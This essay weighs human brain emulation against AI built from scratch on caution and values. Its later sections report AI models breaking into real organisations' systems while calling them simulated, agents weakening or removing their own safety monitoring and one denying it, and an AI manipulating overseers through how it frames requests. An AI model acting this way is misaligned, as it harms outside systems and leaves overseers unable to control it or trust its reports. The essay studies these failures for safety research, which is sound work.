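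How much harm an edit does depends on which values it damages and how badly. Suppose a powerful emulation cares about people's comfort and their freedom, and an edit makes it care somewhat more about comfort. If resources are plentiful, it can still provide nearly all of both, so the edit does little harm. Another edit, which might look just as small in the software, could remove its concern for freedom altogether, and the emulation may then keep everyone comfortable and locked up.

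Losing only some human values could be worse than losing all of them. An AI that cared nothing for people might kill them, but it would have no interest in tormenting them. A human mind that lost its compassion but kept its love of power might want people around so that it could rule them.

For caution in particular, the supporters' argument is strongest while other people can still step in. Patients on dopamine agonists can lose their savings, but their doctors can change the prescription, and most of what the patients care about survives. If Ines became hasty but stayed kind, her board could similarly correct many of her mistakes. But if she had enough power to act before anyone could object, a single hasty decision might cause terrible harm that she couldn't undo, even though she would sincerely regret it.

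## Would an emulated person be more cautious than an AI built from scratch?

An emulated Ines might become reckless with power, lose her work to Marco or edit away her patience, but she could still be the safer choice if an AI built from scratch would be worse. Supporters of emulation therefore need to show that a copied person would handle strange decisions better than a designed mind, which is easier than showing that people are reliably careful.

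### What each mind starts with

Ines would bring decades of experience in dealing with situations where she didn't know what to do. She has asked colleagues for help, made mistakes and felt sorry for people she hurt. Before scanning her, developers could talk to people who had seen how she behaved. An AI built from scratch has no such past. A language model is trained on many accounts of other people's experiences, so it can describe caution well even when nobody knows whether it will act cautiously.

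Developers can also give an AI safeguards that Ines lacks. They can adjust how readily it takes advice, whereas she tends to trust her own reasons too much. They can also turn its mistakes into tests and train the next version to pass them. OpenAI says it did this with models that work on one task for a long time, and that better test results led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer.

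Doing the same to Ines would mean putting a person through thousands of staged failures and altering her brain after each one. Nobody knows how to do that without changing the rest of her.

### Extending human ideas to new cases

An emulated person would have the ability to do human-like philosophy, which may be hard to build into an AI from scratch. Joe Carlsmith describes this ability in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, where he treats philosophy as partly a way to extend familiar ideas to unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but he writes the essay in his own name.

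One of his examples is whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. Existing moral habits don't settle this, and two people who start from the same values could extend them differently. There may be no fact about which of them is right. People might still care a great deal that an AI extends their values as they would, even though they can't say exactly how they would do it. Teaching it ethics would then be less like teaching mathematics, which any intelligent species might work out, and more like bringing it up in a particular culture.

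An emulation would already have a human way of reflecting, but only that of the person copied. Carlsmith notes that people may differ in how they reflect as well as in what they value, so developers who copied Ines would also be choosing her philosophy.

He expects very capable AIs to know how people would extend an idea, but thinks it will be harder to make them act on that knowledge. An AI might predict exactly what Ines would conclude after a year of thought and then do something else. Developers would also struggle to check its work, for the same reason that nobody can check the ethics board's past verdicts.

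Even so, Carlsmith doesn't think an AI has to reason exactly like a person to be safe. It doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill everyone, escape from its developers' computers or lie about its aims. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, it may still be honest whenever it matters. It can often ask when it is unsure, and many philosophical mistakes do limited harm.

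He adds that borderline cases may matter less than ordinary ones. Someone who values life may not care much whether a pattern that copies itself inside a computer counts as alive. That seems right for the pattern but doubtful for Ines's copy. The copy is a borderline case because it has existed for an hour and shares her memories, but neither fact would make it less afraid of deletion.

### Questions an AI can't simply ask

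Carlsmith's hardest example is manipulation. A very capable AI could predict how people would react to almost anything it told them, so it would need to know which kinds of influence are unfair. Brainwashing is obviously unfair, but emotional language often isn't. The AI might be unable to ask for guidance because the situation was too complicated to explain or there was no time. Even if it could ask, it might know that people would say yes to one wording and no to another, so its choice of wording would decide the answer.

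A fast and highly intelligent Ines would have the same difficulty. Her ethics board relies on summaries she writes. If she could predict the verdict each possible summary would produce, asking the board to decide would no longer be enough to leave the decision to it. She would have a human sense of what counts as unfair persuasion, but she developed it among people who could persuade her about as well as she could persuade them.

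### Teaching an AI to ask for help

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by the Berkeley researcher Benjamin Plaut, sets out a research programme for building AI that recognises unfamiliar situations and then asks for help or does something known to be safe. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, so somebody has to tell it.

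Trial and error is no substitute when mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two unmarked actions, one of which leads to a good outcome forever and the other to a bad one forever. By the time it learns which is which, the choice is over. Plaut and his colleagues proved that an agent can cope with such situations if it has a mentor. Let *R*(*T*) be the reward it has lost after *T* steps, compared with what the mentor would have earned on average, and let *Q*(*T*) be the number of times it has asked for help. With the right method,

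R(T)/T → 0 and Q(T)/T → 0

as T grows. The agent's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and so does the share of steps on which it needs help.

The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, and that what it learned in one situation carries over to similar ones. For Ines's question, somebody would have to decide whether deleting a copy is more like killing or forgetting, and people can't agree on that. The agent also learns to do only about as well as its mentor, and no mentor has experience with copied minds.

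Detecting an unfamiliar situation can be difficult even in a video game. In one that Plaut describes, a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent went past it to the right-hand wall, which it had learned to reach instead. They then let the agent hand over to an expert. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than choosing at random which levels to hand over. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of handing over at every step, so the longer it went without finishing, the more likely it was to have handed over. That worked because going to the wrong place did no harm.

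Experiments with language models were more encouraging. Plaut's team gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks and added just one paragraph of instructions, telling them to quit if, for example, they couldn't rule out bad consequences. The models' average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while their helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. However, another AI model gave the scores, and a general reminder to be careful might have worked as well as permission to quit.

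An AI that asks too often would also cause problems. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions, of which 10 are unprecedented. If it recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones, it will ask about roughly 509 decisions, only 9 of them unprecedented. Its supervisors might soon approve requests without reading them.

Some researchers hope to build AI that can extend human values to new situations by itself. They think people first sense that something doesn't fit, then pick out the features that matter, and only then weigh the arguments. Language models are good at weighing arguments but depend on how someone describes the case. Diogenes is said to have answered Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. In an informal test, a Claude model read that Diogenes was gripping "a small, pale, stupid fellow" by the neck, and it took the fellow for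 a human. Many people would make the same mistake from the description alone, but anyone in the room would have seen a chicken. An AI that hears about "clearing a temporary file" could similarly miss that the file is Ines's copy.

Nobody has yet shown that this kind of value learning works. Its supporters also admit that an AI better at applying values to new cases would probably be more capable in other ways, including dangerous ones.

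### Mistaking the real world for a test

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them online.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a real company's database. It kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic later showed the evidence to separate instances of the same model, one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion at only about 1% of its steps.

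Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mentioned the possibility more often but carried on. When a message said outright that the target was real, the model abandoned its original approach, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier.

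Another model stopped its attack when it realised its surroundings were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the situation. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company and assumed it had permission.

Anthropic blames biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to hide what had happened and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. When it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic still finds the lower rate concerning. It is cautious about the result because the newer models did harm only after saying the setting was simulated, which this time was true.

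In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened its internal safety monitoring. One took an instruction not to send messages to cover security alerts too. The other removed a safety monitor while copying code and then wrongly denied it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI says that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. The agents evidently recognised the question but weren't cautious enough to ask somebody.

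People also stick to a plan while sincerely believing they have an open mind, as the chess players did. A human security tester might have been quicker to stop, if only out of fear of prison. But an emulation would have its own reason to mistake reality for a test, because its makers would test it so often. Suppose they start 999 staged runs from Ines's saved state for each real job. If she can't tell them apart, she should put the chance that she is in a test at 99.9%. She could be right about those odds and still do terrible harm in the one real run. To be safe, she would have to treat serious consequences as real even when she was almost sure they weren't. An AI built from scratch needs the same habit but may be easier to train. Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning in its models.

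### Would emulation arrive in time?

Developers may never face a simple choice between Ines and an AI built from scratch, because AI of human ability will probably come first. Scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, even if they were faster than today's. Working out the brain's learning rules may require experiments on cells that take one to three months to mature. Researchers would also want to try the whole procedure on mice before scanning a volunteer.

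A very capable AI could analyse the images and design the experiments, but it couldn't make the cells grow much faster. Even with its help, emulating a person might take six months if everything went well and more than a year otherwise, and AI would keep improving in the meantime.

Early emulations would also be expensive. Running one would cost $40,000 an hour. At up to five times human speed, the equivalent of one hour of Ines's work would cost at least $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a human lawyer. With 1% of the AI chips expected to exist in 2027, developers could run about 50 emulations. They would need a strong reason to want a particular human mind, and for many purposes they could consult the living person instead.

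Emulation would be most useful if governments paused AI development for long enough to finish it. Suppose that would take 12 months, and that the pause has a constant monthly rate of collapse, *h*. Research money spent now might bring the finish forward by *d* months, but this changes the outcome only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed during those months. The chance of that is

e^(−h(12 − d)) − e^(−12h)

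By one rough estimate, spending $100 million before the pause would save 0.3 months. If the pause is expected to last a year (h = 1/12), the chance that this spending lets researchers finish before the pause ends, when they otherwise wouldn't, is about 0.9%. The chance is lower if the pause is much more or much less stable. A very stable pause would give researchers time to finish anyway. These figures are largely guesses, and a breakthrough in scanning or a much larger budget could change them.

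Carlsmith suggests an order that fits this timing better. Developers would first build AIs safe enough for simpler work, then use them to prepare for questions that need a more human way of reflecting, perhaps by developing emulation. He worries that manipulation has to be dealt with earlier, since the AIs helping with the research could already manipulate the researchers.

### What half an emulation could do

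Some opponents of emulation research share Eth's worry that brain research could produce an AI without human compassion before it produces an emulation. Researchers may understand some of the methods Ines's brain uses to learn long before they can copy her, and AI developers could adopt them. At least one company, Flourish, already hopes that brain data will help reveal the brain's "core algorithm."

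Researchers might also use machine learning to fill gaps in what they know about the brain. Training a replacement part to be useful is easier than making it work as the human part did. The result might resemble Ines for half a minute, then become less like her as its substitute learning rules changed it.

If a project had a 5% chance of producing a faithful emulation and otherwise only sped up dangerous AI, success would have to do more than 19 times as much good as failure did harm for the project to do more good than harm on average. But the harm from failure may be small. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress, and one rough estimate is that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The harm could be larger if a project came close to succeeding, because its researchers would have learned far more about how brains think.

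Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, is worth supporting. A wiring map doesn't directly reveal how neurons learn, which is the part AI developers would most want to borrow. But it might help researchers find the circuits behind compassion and other social feelings, which would give anyone who did build brain-like AI a better idea of how to include them. Some opponents of emulation research partly accept this case for mapping. A funder who agreed could pay for maps but not for research on learning rules, though a faithful emulation of Ines would still need both.
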